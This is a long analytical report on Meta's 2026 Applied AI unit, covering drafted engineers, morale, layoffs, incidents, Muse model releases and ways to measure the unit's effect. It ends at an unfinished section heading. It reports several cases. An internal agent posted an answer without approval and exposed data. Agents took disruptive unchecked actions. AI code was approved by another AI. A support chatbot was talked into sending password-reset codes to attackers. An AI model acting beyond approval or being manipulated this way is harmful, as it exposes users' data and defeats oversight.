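Applied AI can explain only part of the fall in the score. The unit had about 6,500 of the roughly 67,500 people who remained after the layoffs, or 9.6%. If its members had been as satisfied as everyone else before they moved, and none of them gave a favorable answer afterward, the company's score would have fallen by about seven points (9.6% of 74). The other 12 points would have to come from people outside the unit. This assumes that the unit's members were as likely to respond as their colleagues, but even if they were somewhat more likely, most of the fall would have come from elsewhere.

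The layoffs and the recording program affected far more people than the transfers to Applied AI did. The transfers also left other teams with fewer engineers, so someone who stayed on a team that had shrunk by a third could be unhappy about the unit without ever working in it.

### The livestream and the memos

On June 2, the day of Kasriel's memo, Bosworth told staff at the weekly "Tuesdays with Boz" session that the "vibes are off", according to PetaPixel's *Meta is Increasing the Snack Budget After Staff Morale Plummets* (2026). He thought morale was close to the worst he had seen in 20 years at the company and compared it to the period of the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

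The following week an employee interrupted a livestreamed meeting open to thousands of staff and demanded that the hosts tell an AI executive that he was "a piece of shit". WIRED heard a recording and published the story without naming the executive. The outburst made the unit's troubles much more widely known, though it is little evidence of what other employees thought.

Zuckerberg wrote to the whole company on a Friday, apparently June 12. He acknowledged that the recent changes had "caused distress" and wrote that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more." He wanted Meta to be the best place for talented people to "make an impact", but many people in Applied AI felt they could no longer do that. He did not propose to close the unit or send everyone back.

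Chief product officer Chris Cox was blunter, speaking of the "insanity of this company" and comparing the period to "running a marathon in the middle of a hailstorm", The Next Web reports. He also asked employees to be realistic about AI, which he said was neither "god" nor "the devil".

On Monday, June 15, Bosworth posted a longer apology, which WIRED obtained. He wrote that management had done an "atrocious" job of rolling out the new organization. He said that in the rush to compete, he and the other executives had lost sight of how it looked to employees and had damaged their trust that Meta would value their particular expertise and help them advance. The point about expertise would apply, for example, to someone who had spent years on video compression and now wrote coding puzzles.

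Bosworth apologized for how Meta had carried out the plan but still supported the plan itself. Tech Brew makes the same observation about the company as a whole. Bosworth told employees to expect "tough trade-offs for a while" over computing power, which was in short supply, and assured them that Meta did not see AI as a complete replacement for people. "AI won't take your job," he wrote, "but someone who knows AI might." In April he had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. The two statements are compatible, but employees could reasonably ask how many people Meta would need to direct and review the agents.

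Saba sent the unit his own message, saying that anyone who had felt forced to join could now apply for other jobs at Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*. Two months earlier, he had told employees that the transfers "aren't optional".

He also planned to extend the unit's work to security, debugging and product development, which were closer to what many of the engineers had done before. A security engineer could build a program with a hidden vulnerability and score the model on whether it finds and fixes it. Engineers can often score debugging tasks with ordinary tests. Product development is much harder to score because tests can't measure whether people will like a feature, so engineers would have to write criteria and judge the results themselves. If the plan worked, MSL would get more varied data and the engineers could use more of their expertise.

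### What management conceded

The most important concession for the unit's structure was a limit of about 20 direct reports per manager, instead of up to 50. The Next Web credits Zuckerberg with the decision, while IBTimes UK lists it among Bosworth's pledges. Bosworth also promised fewer manager changes during reorganizations, more attention to career paths and optional AI coaching.

A limit of 20 people per manager gives each person up to two and a half times as much of a manager's time as a team of 50 does, but it is still far above the seven Spicer recommended. The limit also meant that Meta needed more managers, weeks after it had eliminated management jobs. At least some former managers already worked in the unit.

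Employees could apply for other jobs but had no right to return to their old teams. To move, they needed a vacancy and a manager willing to hire them, and Meta had recently closed 6,000 open positions. Staying in the unit had also become less attractive. In April the unit had offered protection from the May layoffs, but Zuckerberg had since said that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

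Letting people apply elsewhere was a risk for Saba because the engineers other teams most wanted could leave most easily, and they were probably also the ones who could write the hardest problems. But an engineer who hates the work may write poor problems, and a faulty problem can be worse than none because it can teach a model to cheat. A smaller unit of willing people might well have produced better data.

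Career paths were a hard problem because Meta had always rewarded engineers for their impact, and it needed a way to judge the impact of someone who writes training tasks. Counting the tasks would encourage people to write many easy ones. A better measure would be how many of a person's tasks pass the checks and are still hard enough to teach the current model something. But an engineer's rating would then depend partly on how quickly the model improved, which they can't control.

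Management also increased the budgets for snacks, travel and social events, and Zuckerberg suggested a company-wide AI hackathon, an event where people build things together over a day or two. Employees openly disliked that idea. Tech Brew writes that the fixes "essentially amount to more social events and better snacks". This is unfair, because the limit on team size and Saba's message both addressed employees' complaints. Still, it's understandable that people who had just lost colleagues didn't appreciate the better snacks.

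### Orosz's criticism and Meta's case

On June 16, the day after Bosworth's post, Orosz accused Meta's leaders of destroying in a few weeks an engineering culture that had worked for two decades. In the 2010s the company's motto was "move fast and break things". By the early 2020s it had settled on moving fast with stable infrastructure, and engineers had a lot of freedom to decide what was worth building. Orosz argues that Meta had always treated engineering as a source of profit but was now treating engineers as a cost to reduce.

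Orosz's figures for the transfers vary. In June, according to The Next Web's summary, he put the share of engineers reassigned from core product, infrastructure and security teams at 30% to 50%. In August he wrote in *The Pulse* that Meta had moved about 20% to 30% of its software engineers. He also estimated that one in five or six of the company's engineers (17% to 20%) might be labeling data full-time. Some of the difference arises because the June figure covers only certain teams, while the others cover the whole company. Even the lowest figure is a large share of engineers to move with almost no notice.

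Orosz also criticized Meta for considering employees' use of AI tokens in performance reviews. Engineers responded by using tokens for the sake of it, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", which makes token counts a poor measure of useful work. The Information reported, according to The Next Web, that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. With about 75,000 employees, that is roughly 27 million tokens per person per day. The total doesn't show how much was wasted, because agents can use that many tokens in legitimate work by repeatedly rereading the same files.

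On May 30 hackers began taking over Instagram accounts, including some belonging to well-known people, by getting Meta's AI support chatbot to send password-reset codes to the hackers' email addresses. Tech Brew puts the number of accounts in the thousands. Meta's chief information security officer left days later. Orosz blames the company's poor response partly on the transfers, which had taken engineers from the security teams.

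The transfers probably didn't create the weakness, though they may have slowed the response. Meta introduced the chatbot in March and didn't begin forcing engineers to move until April. The failure better fits Orosz's wider complaint that Meta had become careless about what it released in its hurry to use AI.

Meta argued that it needed a much better coding model, that only skilled engineers could make the data such a model required, and that the product teams could manage with fewer people once agents did more of the work. The company also had the money to absorb the disruption, with revenue of $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 33% from a year earlier. That quarter ended before the compulsory transfers began, so its revenue doesn't show whether the transfers did any harm.

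The disagreement is largely about timing. If agents improved quickly, a smaller team could soon do the larger one's work, and the months of disruption would seem justified. Otherwise, Meta would have weakened the products that earned its money for the sake of a model that still needed help. Meta moved the engineers before finding out whether agents could take over their work, when it could have waited until it was clear that a team's agents could do so.

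Meta's old culture also made this more dangerous than it would have been elsewhere. In 2022 Orosz found surprisingly little automated testing or documentation at the company, and very few comments in its code. That works while the people who wrote the software still maintain it. When they leave, their knowledge goes with them, and an agent that relies on documentation will struggle as much as a new colleague would. Engineers in Applied AI could still answer questions from their old teams, but those who quit could not. Orosz reported that since May a growing number of Meta's engineers had been signing up for interview preparation services.

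## July to December 2026: internal results and the return of managers

In early June 2026, while employees were protesting, Bosworth told staff in an internal post that Meta's code changes had more than tripled in a year. The improvements that reached users had grown by only about a third. Reuters published the figures on August 26, along with internal data showing that serious failures had become more common. Meta confirmed much of the rest of Reuters' investigation but declined to comment on this data, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

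### Code, features and failures

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares each of the four measures with the previous year. The third column below shows the results with the previous year set to 100.

| Measure | Change in a year | 100 became | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 320 | How large or useful each change was |
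| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | 136 | How much users valued them |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 140 | How much harm each one did |
| Time employees spent resolving incidents | +70% | 170 | Why the work took longer |

Cornelißen traces the first two figures to Bosworth's post. The incident figures may come from another document and cover slightly different months, so any comparison between the two pairs is rough.

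The first figure counts changes to software that Meta's own systems and engineers depend on. Many of these changes, such as making a database cheaper to run, have no visible effect for users even when they succeed. Others take months to produce benefits. The gap between 220% and 36% therefore doesn't mean that most of the new code was useless. But a count of code changes is easy to inflate. An agent can split one repair into five changes, and engineers who knew that managers were looking at their AI use had a reason to let it do so.

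The second figure is closer to what Meta wants, though a new button and a new product may each count as one change. Most companies would be pleased with a 36% increase in a year. It's also in line with the 30% rise in output per engineer that Li had reported in January.

A 36% rise in output per person looks poor only beside Project OT, which included scenarios for shrinking some teams by up to 60%. If a team loses 60% of its members, each remaining member must produce two and a half times as much to maintain the team's output. With a 36% rise, the team can lose only about 26% of its members before its output falls. If executives had used the number of code changes instead, they could have concluded that the same team could lose 69%. It isn't known which measure they had in mind in January, but a 60% cut looks feasible only when judged by code changes. Even the 26% estimate is generous, because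 it depends on agents having caused the whole increase.

Incidents rose by 40% while infrastructure changes rose by 220%, so incidents per change fell by more than half. The rate per change that reached users barely moved. Agents may not have made the average change any riskier, but users are affected by the total number of failures, not the rate.

The 70% increase in time spent resolving incidents is more worrying. If the number of incidents rose by 40%, each took about 21% more work on average. The failures may have been bigger, the code may have been harder to understand because no person had written it, or the engineers who knew the system may have left the team. A company-wide total isn't detailed enough to separate these explanations. The incident count also depends on what engineers classify as major, and better monitoring would raise it.

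None of this measures what Applied AI produced. Employees all over Meta were using agents, while the unit's engineers mostly wrote training tasks, which never reach a user. The model that Meta says their data helped train came out in July, a month after Bosworth's post. Some engineers may have used an early version, but that could hardly have changed a full-year figure. If Applied AI affected the four figures by June, it probably did so by taking engineers from other teams.

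### Outages and the missing engineers

Meta's systems had problems before the compulsory transfers began in April. The Next Web writes that infrastructure teams had reported warning signs about reliability as early as March. In the same month, an internal AI agent caused a serious security incident. ACS's *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* reports that an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and the agent published an answer without waiting for approval. The answer was wrong, and a second employee followed it. For nearly two hours, engineers could then see a large amount of user and company data they were not authorized to see.

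Meta classified the incident as "Sev 1". ACS calls this the company's highest severity level, while The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* calls it the second highest. The Decoder is probably right, since Meta's engineers use "SEV0" for a full outage. Meta said that nobody had misused user data, and that the engineer could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. That may be true, but a company that gives agents to tens of thousands of people has to expect that some people will believe a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

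According to The Next Web, an internal post in April warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", so the transfers can't have started the problem. They may have made it worse, and the usual example is the takeover of Instagram accounts that began on May 30.

Gergely Orosz quotes an explanation of the attack by Siddharth Sundharam, a software engineer. The attacker needed only the victim's username and an internet connection that appeared to come from near the victim's city. The attacker told Meta's support chatbot that someone had hacked the account and asked it to send the verification code to a new email address. The chatbot sent it, the attacker typed it back in, and Meta supplied a link for setting a new password. The code proved only that the attacker controlled the new mailbox, and Meta apparently never checked whether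 that address belonged to the account's owner. One of the accounts the hackers reached was the dormant page of the Obama White House.

Orosz blames a combination of the transfers, the layoffs and careless use of AI, based partly on accounts from people inside Meta. They told him that Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its staff, including some of its most senior people, to data work and layoffs. He also heard that engineers had spent two months merging AI-written changes that only another AI had reviewed. His sources are anonymous, but they were describing things they could see for themselves.

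The rest is inference. Orosz writes that the change behind the flaw "looked like one of these" unreviewed changes, and that a fully staffed team would have been watching for this kind of breach. The chatbot is older than the transfers, but if a later change introduced the flaw, as Orosz suspects, it could have been missed because the team had just lost its experts. A technical account of the failure would settle this. Meta published one after its worst previous outage, in 2021, but had not done so for this failure by mid-June.

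His second point is more persuasive. Meta seems to have noticed the attack only when users complained on social media, and it fixed the flaw on Monday, June 1. Noticing an attack quickly takes people who know what normal activity looks like, and half of those people had left. But the attack came on a weekend, when most teams have fewer people working anyway.

Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, announced his departure on June 2. Orosz suspects, without offering evidence, that Rosen had warned against weakening the security teams and been ignored. Rosen may equally have left because he was responsible for the breach, or may have arranged to leave long before it.

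Orosz also mentions a severe outage of Facebook and Instagram around June 12 but doesn't give a cause. The outage is weak evidence about staffing, because a network configuration error took down all of Meta's services for seven hours in 2021, when the company wasn't drafting engineers into data work.

Management's behavior is better evidence that the remaining teams were stretched. Orosz reports that Meta gave generous share grants to several engineers it considered essential to those teams. In Britain, where the law requires consultation before layoffs, several infrastructure and security teams learned at the end of the consultation that Meta would not lay off any of their engineers after all. Managers presumably decided that these teams could not spare anyone else.

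The growth in code and the loss of engineers also compounded each other. If a team lost 30% of its engineers (the low end of what Orosz heard from infrastructure teams) while its code changes grew by 220%, each remaining engineer would have about 4.6 times as many changes to review as before. That workload would help explain why some engineers let an AI review code for them.

The best-supported explanation for Meta's failures is therefore that it let agents act and write code without enough checking, which it was already doing in March. The transfers probably made Meta slower to notice and repair failures, but it is unproven whether they caused any particular outage. Meta could find out by comparing teams that lost half their engineers with teams that lost few, before and after April. Orosz still links the outages to the transfers, but his September article includes no such comparison.

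### Zuckerberg's forecast

On July 2 Zuckerberg told staff at a town hall that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He also said that the reorganization had not been as "clean" as it could have been and that executives had misjudged its timing. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, and Aaj TV carried its report as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

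Applied AI was also four months old, but he seems to have meant agents in general, including those from other companies. He recalled that when the executives planned the restructuring in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His top people were worried at the time that Meta would adapt too slowly. This account is fairly sympathetic to the decision and comes from the man who made it, but it does explain why Meta moved thousands of engineers before it had evidence that agents could do their work. The executives were planning for the agents they expected to have by the summer.

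Zuckerberg then made a new forecast that Meta would begin seeing more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, according to Aaj TV. Counted from the town hall, that means between October 2, 2026 and January 2, 2027, so the forecast had four weeks left on December 5.

It's hard to say what would count as success. "Benefits from AI investments" could include better-targeted advertising, which wouldn't show whether agents can replace most of a product team. The fairest test would be to repeat Bosworth's comparison for the second half of the year and see whether features had begun to catch up with code. The Next Web also thinks this would settle the argument.

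The forecast mattered to investors as well as employees. Analysts expected Meta's spending on AI infrastructure to use up all the cash its operations generated in 2026, according to estimates from the financial data company LSEG, which Politis cites from the Reuters investigation. In August, The Next Web reports, Bosworth told employees to stop using AI gains as a reason to ask for time off.

Zuckerberg still believed in the idea behind the reorganization, though he had revised the timetable and perhaps how openly he talked about it. In a 6,500-word essay published over the summer, he predicted plenty of jobs across the economy but wrote that "company sizes may shrink", as they had in the change from industrial giants to technology companies.

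### What Meta's engineers reported in October

The best evidence for the forecast comes from Meta itself. On October 15, its engineering blog published *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A small team built Forum, a separate app for Facebook groups, from scratch, with an agent doing much of the work.

The engineers distinguish two ways of using AI. In the first, a person carries out every step and the AI helps, by completing a line of code or answering a question, so the work can go no faster than the person. In the second, the engineer sets a goal and the agent plans, writes the code, builds the app, tests it, corrects it and repeats the cycle. The engineer watches, steps in if the agent makes a mistake and approves the result. Several such cycles can run at once. Guo and colleagues say they have only partly reached the second way, which is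 their target, since some stages still need an engineer in every cycle.

The team first had to write precise plans, because agents tend to fail on vague instructions that an engineer could often interpret. Automatic checks then showed the agent whether the app had built correctly, passed its tests and matched the design on screen. Other agents tapped through the live app as a person would and reported anything that had stopped working. Agents also helped with problems after the launch.

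The team judged its success by the number of changes that built correctly and passed both the tests and review, not by the amount of code. An engineer signed off on everything that Meta released, whereas in the spring, according to Orosz's sources, an AI often wrote a change and another AI approved it.

The blog post also offers a plausible reason for the gap in Bosworth's figures. Guo and colleagues write that when automatic checks are weak, agents produce code that looks finished but isn't, and engineers spend their time reviewing it instead of writing their own. At such a company, code changes would increase much faster than features. By this account, how much work Meta can hand to agents depends on how far it can trust the checks. Writing these checks is much like writing graders for training tasks, so Applied AI's engineers had been practicing a useful skill, even if they didn't enjoy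 it.

Forum is a favorable case, though, because a new app has no old code that only a few people understand, and few users are affected if it breaks. Instagram has about two billion users, and Meta had hoped to need fewer people on the teams that maintain such products. Guo and colleagues also work for Meta and were reporting on their own project, and companies don't often publish engineering posts about apps that their agents failed to build.

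A second post, *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026), followed four days later. It covers the part of an agent system that receives a request and decides which specialized component should handle it. Rath, Jindal and Verma report that Meta's agents became noticeably more efficient and accurate when this part had less information and fewer tasks.

The two posts show that some Meta teams had learned to use agents well by October, within the period Zuckerberg had named. They are about particular projects, so they can't show whether the whole company had begun to benefit. The forecast looked more plausible in early December than in August but remained unproven.

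### Applied AI asks for managers

In September Meta began asking individual contributors in Applied AI whether they would like to be managers again. Business Insider reported this, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Tronco summarized the report in Fortune on September 12. The contributors could decline, and the request was part of a recent reorganization within the unit. Meta did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

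Former managers who agreed to manage again in September were returning to a kind of job that Meta had cut twice in three years. In 2023 the company told many managers to take a job without direct reports or leave, and the layoffs of May 2026 fell disproportionately on managers. But a manager's work is easier to explain to a future employer than a year of writing coding puzzles, and it may well have been more appealing.

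The unit needed more managers because of the June limit of about 20 direct reports per manager. If the unit really had teams of 50, its 130 or so first-line managers could supervise only 2,600 people under the new limit, so Saba had to find more managers or lose more than half his staff. Business Insider's sources apparently didn't say how many people Meta asked or how many accepted.

This was a retreat from the most extreme part of Saba's plan, but it doesn't show exactly what went wrong. Meta had changed the ratio under pressure from employees, and it has published nothing on whether teams of 50 produced worse training data than smaller ones. The arrangement was also never tested fairly, because Meta had drafted most of the unit's employees. The request does suggest that AI tools had not taken over enough of managers' work for Meta to do without managers. Within six months, Applied AI had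 begun to repeat the reversal that Spicer described from the 1980s and 1990s.

### The unit in December 2026

No news report from October to early December 2026 appears to give Applied AI's current size, name a new leader or describe a change in its work. The latest known facts date from the summer and September.

The unit has probably shrunk since June. Late that month a memo promised to "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help with AI training. Business Insider reported the memo first, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). This was a bigger concession than Saba's earlier message, which had left people to find their own vacancies. Politis writes that Meta let some of the engineers return to their previous teams. Neither source reports how many left. In June Orosz estimated that 4,000 to 5,000 of the unit's 6,500 people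 were software engineers, whom other teams would have been most eager to take back.

Not everyone wanted to leave. One engineer in the unit told Orosz the work was motivating and interesting because they kept switching technologies, and said they expected more ordinary software engineering after the training phase. Most of the others he talked to found it hard to stay motivated.

No report of a leadership change has named Saba, so he presumably still runs the unit. Tronco wrote in September that Applied AI trains models, speeds up their use in Meta's products and connects research with products. That is broader than the job Saba described in March. The unit's purpose may have expanded, which would fit his June plan to widen its work, but the description may also be a journalist's loose summary, since MSL trains Meta's largest models.

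On September 28, Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, a new organization to help businesses use AI to grow, and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to lead it as chief enterprise platform officer. The organization could use Applied AI's work, because agents that do office work for paying customers need the same kinds of tasks and evaluations that Applied AI makes. No report appears to connect the platform with Applied AI or with the similarly named Enterprise Solutions, one of the other groups Meta staffed in May.

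## Meta's models since April 2026 and the unit's part in them

Meta's models improved quickly in 2026. In April the first Muse model trailed its rivals on most tests, and by October Meta was reporting the best results available on several tests of agents. Applied AI was meant to speed up this progress. But Meta also changed its computers, training methods and research staff around the same time, and it has published nothing that separates the unit's contribution from the effects of these other changes.

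### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it was the company's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps and can try another strategy if the first fails. It could also use software tools and direct several other agents. Unlike the Llama models, it was not available for download.

In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark came first on two benchmarks. It scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions from OpenAI's health benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 40.1%. Muse Spark scored 74.8% on DeepSearchQA, which tests how well an agent finds answers by browsing the web, against 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports both results and also mentions critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained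 benchmark answers.

Neither test involves writing software. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab*, Muse Spark was much worse than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 at everyday coding, and Meta admitted this. Gizmodo judged that the model was not yet competing for first place in most categories, and noted that Meta had not published a paper with its scores.

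Muse Spark 1.1 followed on July 9. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reports Meta's claim that the model beat Google's latest Gemini model on coding and reasoning benchmarks. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, described it as strong at using tools but roughly second-tier overall, though cheaper than its peers. Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, told Zuckerberg much the same on the company's July earnings call. Zuckerberg didn't dispute it, and replied that the model was very impressive for its size. Osmani, in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, called the release "a real turnaround" and thought the skeptical first reactions had undersold it.

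Two more versions came out at intervals of about four weeks, Muse Spark 1.2 on August 5 and 1.3 on September 2, according to a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. By then Meta's rivals had also released newer models, and reviewers were comparing Meta's with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a downloadable model with 30 billion weights. Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model, which means it learned by imitating that model. Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for running an agent on one's own computer.

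Muse Wonder and a companion model, Muse Wonder Full, arrived on October 12. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in the quarterly results that Meta (2026) published nine days later. The launch announcement, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), reports state-of-the-art results on important benchmarks for agents, memory and coding. Three of the tests it describes are close to real jobs:

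| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Produce legal work from source documents, following detailed instructions |
| FocusBench | Keep working toward a difficult goal when it runs into obstacles |
| SWE-Marathon | Carry out software projects that take a long time |

Most of the scores for the Muse models come from Meta's own tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that puts models from different companies on a common scale, does not appear to have scored any of them. After what happened with Llama 4, an outside score would be stronger evidence than another from Meta.

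Still, Meta's models clearly got better. Its rivals were improving too, so if Meta went from trailing them to leading on some tests, it must have improved faster on those tests. But catching up is easier than leading, because other companies have already found which methods work, and Meta could hire some of the people who found them.

It's harder to tell whether Applied AI sped up the progress. Meta took a year to get from Llama 4 to Muse Spark, then made its next four main releases at intervals of 92, 27, 28 and 40 days. These intervals don't show how fast the models improved, because a company can release the same improvement in one large step or several small ones. A better measure would be how much Meta's scores rose per month before and after the unit began delivering tasks. Calculating the earlier rate would take at least two comparable models from before the unit's work, and there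 is only Muse Spark, because Llama 4 came from different teams using different methods.

### Which releases came too early

The table shows the number of weeks since March 3, when the press first reported Saba's announcement, and since May 20, the day of the layoffs. About 4,500 of the unit's 6,500 people probably joined on or after May 20.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Weeks after the announcement | Weeks after May 20 | Could the unit's tasks have helped? |
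|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | 5 | – | Almost certainly not |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | 18 | 7 | Yes, mostly tasks from early members |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 22 | 11 | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | 23 | 12 | Indirectly, through the model it imitates |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | 26 | 15 | Yes |
| Muse Wonder | October 12 | 32 | 21 | Yes |

Saba had only volunteers in the five weeks before Muse Spark's release. For their work to improve the model, they would have had to learn the job, then write and check tasks, and MSL would have had to train the model on those tasks and retest it, all before the release. A few late evaluations might have been useful, but Wang's division achieved the April scores essentially without Applied AI.

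Muse Spark 1.1 is the first model that could have benefited from the unit's work. Meta told Reuters that the engineers' data had helped train a July model, which was almost certainly Muse Spark 1.1, because the lab's other main release that month, Muse Image, generates pictures. But developers normally finish training a model some time before they release it, so most of the people who joined in late May and June had only a few weeks to contribute.

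The Muse Spark versions are a better place to look for the unit's effect than Muse Wonder. On the July call, Zuckerberg said Meta trains a series of progressively larger models, which he called a "scaling ladder", and he put Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 on an early rung. If the base model changed little between versions, most of the improvement must have come from post-training, which uses the unit's tasks.

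If the unit made a big difference, Meta's coding scores should have risen more between Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.3 than its scores in subjects such as health, where software engineers have no special knowledge. Even a clearly larger rise in coding would not prove that the unit caused it, because Meta knew in April that coding was a weakness and had good reason to put more computing power and bought data into it as well.

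### Who has credited the engineers

Two statements link employees' work to a better model: Meta's reply to Reuters about the July model, and Saba's summer memo. In the memo, Saba gave MetaCode's users some of the credit for Muse Spark 1.1. Those users were engineers across Meta doing their ordinary jobs, so his statement isn't really about the tasks his unit wrote.

In these statements, neither Meta nor Saba said how much the model improved. Both had a reason to describe the data as useful, since Meta was answering an unflattering investigation and Saba was asking engineers for more corrections. Wang's researchers can judge this better because they train the models and can see what happens when they add or remove a set of tasks.

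Watermelon, the internal model that was due to train on those corrections, may have become Muse Wonder, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

Meta told its investors even less. Its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) doesn't mention Applied AI or training data made by employees. Zuckerberg had a chance to bring up either when Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked how the lab was performing and what lasting advantages it was building. He talked about data from customers instead, describing a "flywheel" in which Meta learns from how people use a product and improves it, which brings in more people and more data.

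He also said a research lab should be well managed, with "low drama". Bosworth had apologized six weeks earlier for the "atrocious" way management had introduced the new organization.

Zuckerberg probably didn't think of Applied AI as one of his main selling points, since he left it out while talking at length about chips, data centers and the size of models. He may have had other reasons, though. Companies seldom tell competitors where their training data comes from, and he may not have wanted to invite questions about a unit that had just been in the news for its low morale.

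The October call was similar, at least in Zuckerberg's opening remarks. In the abridged Chinese translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), he thanks all of Meta's employees but does not single out the unit. He also says he expects continued scaling to be enough to reach superintelligence. The abridgement could have dropped a passing mention of Applied AI, but probably not a whole passage about it.

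Zuckerberg also said that Meta had begun testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the company's recommendation and advertising systems by itself. Whoever deserves the credit for the model, these tests are a step toward the unit's original goal of having agents build Meta's products, as Saba wanted.

The Muse Wonder announcement comes closest to describing the unit's work. In it, Meta credits "the work of teams across Meta" and says it trained both models on "diverse, long-running tasks" so that they could keep making progress on software projects. Experienced engineers could well have written such tasks, but so could contractors or other AI models, and Meta doesn't say in the announcement who wrote them.

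### What else changed

Meta attributes Muse Wonder Full's advantage over Muse Spark 1.3 on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model. The company tested both models, at several levels of reasoning effort, on one set of tasks representing what it had focused on in post-training and another set it had not targeted. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks as they reasoned more, but at the same score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones.

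If that is right, this part of the improvement came from pretraining, where Applied AI has little to contribute. The unit could still have raised scores on the targeted tasks, which the comparison excludes by design. Training on a wider variety of tasks can also help a model with unfamiliar ones, so if Meta trained Muse Wonder on more varied tasks than Muse Spark 1.3, the plot can't separate that effect from the effect of pretraining.

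To train larger models, Meta is building a larger computer, Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site was running ordinary web traffic two years earlier. Prometheus connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, across several buildings so that they work as a single machine. Meta used the completed first phase to train the Muse models and plans to expand the system to about a million GPUs. Lee and colleagues say that it allows larger models than were practical before and lets a model take in more text at once, which should help with long tasks.

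At this scale, reliability matters almost as much as the number of chips, because a fault in one machine can stop an entire training run. Muse Wonder's training had about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be one every 28 minutes on a run with 100,000 GPUs. Even so, more than 85% of the capacity in pretraining runs and more than 90% in reinforcement learning runs went into useful work. Better reliability allows more training in the same number of days, and the resulting improvement could easily look like the effect of better tasks.

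Meta's methods were improving before the unit existed. VibeCodeHQ reports that the company said in April that its rebuilt pretraining system could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Applied AI can't have contributed to that gain. If Wang's researchers could make one gain of that size before the first Muse release, they may well have made others afterward.

Meta also kept recruiting. Luke Metz, a well-known researcher who had worked at OpenAI and the startup Thinking Machines, joined MSL in late August and reports to Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). He arrived seven weeks before Muse Wonder, probably too late to contribute much to it, but most of the many other recruits had been there longer.

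Finally, Meta could still buy data, including from Scale AI, which it partly owns. Meta tested Muse Wonder in some areas far from software engineering, such as law, finance and health. Its main use for the models is also far from software engineering: a personal agent called Muse, launched in September. Zuckerberg said in October that people use it most for shopping. Coding tasks may teach a model to plan and to check its own work, which is also useful for booking a trip. But lawyers probably wrote or checked many of the legal tasks, and few of Saba's engineers are lawyers.

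### Training with and without the unit's tasks

Meta could measure the unit's contribution with an experiment called an ablation. MSL would post-train two copies of one base model in the same way and with the same amount of computing power, except that only one copy would practice on Applied AI's tasks in addition to all the others. Apart from chance, the difference between their scores would be the effect of the unit's tasks. Prometheus, the new researchers and the new methods would not affect the comparison, because both copies would benefit from them equally.

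This would show whether the tasks helped, but not whether the engineers were a good choice to write them. To test that, MSL would need to train another copy of the model on tasks from an outside vendor, spending the same amount as it had on Applied AI's tasks. The unit's tasks could be useful even if a vendor could supply equally good ones for less money.

Chance is a bigger problem than it may seem. If a model solves a share p of the n tasks in a benchmark, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far the score is likely to be off by luck, is

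√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves 70% of 500 tasks, this comes to about two percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it would have to exceed 5.7 points before Meta could be fairly confident that it wasn't luck. A benchmark of 5,000 tasks would lower that threshold to 1.8 points. Comparing the two models task by task would also help, since many tasks would be easy for both or hard for both. Two training runs can turn out differently even with identical data, so MSL would need to repeat the experiment several times. The evaluation tasks should come from people outside Applied AI, so that neither copy has an unfair advantage.

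Repeating all this with a model as large as Muse Wonder would be very expensive. MSL could start with a small model, but a task can be too hard for a small model and just right for a large one. MSL could reduce this problem by training a medium-sized model repeatedly, leaving out a different type of task each time. Saba could also use the results to decide what his engineers should write next.

Wang's researchers have probably run small experiments of this kind already, since developers need a way to choose their data. Meta's research teams have published similar comparisons for their own coding models. A positive result for Applied AI would have been a good answer to the employees who said their work had no purpose, and Meta could have given them the number without revealing how it makes the tasks. Meta may have had no clear result by June, when most of the unit had just arrived.

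### What the unit costs

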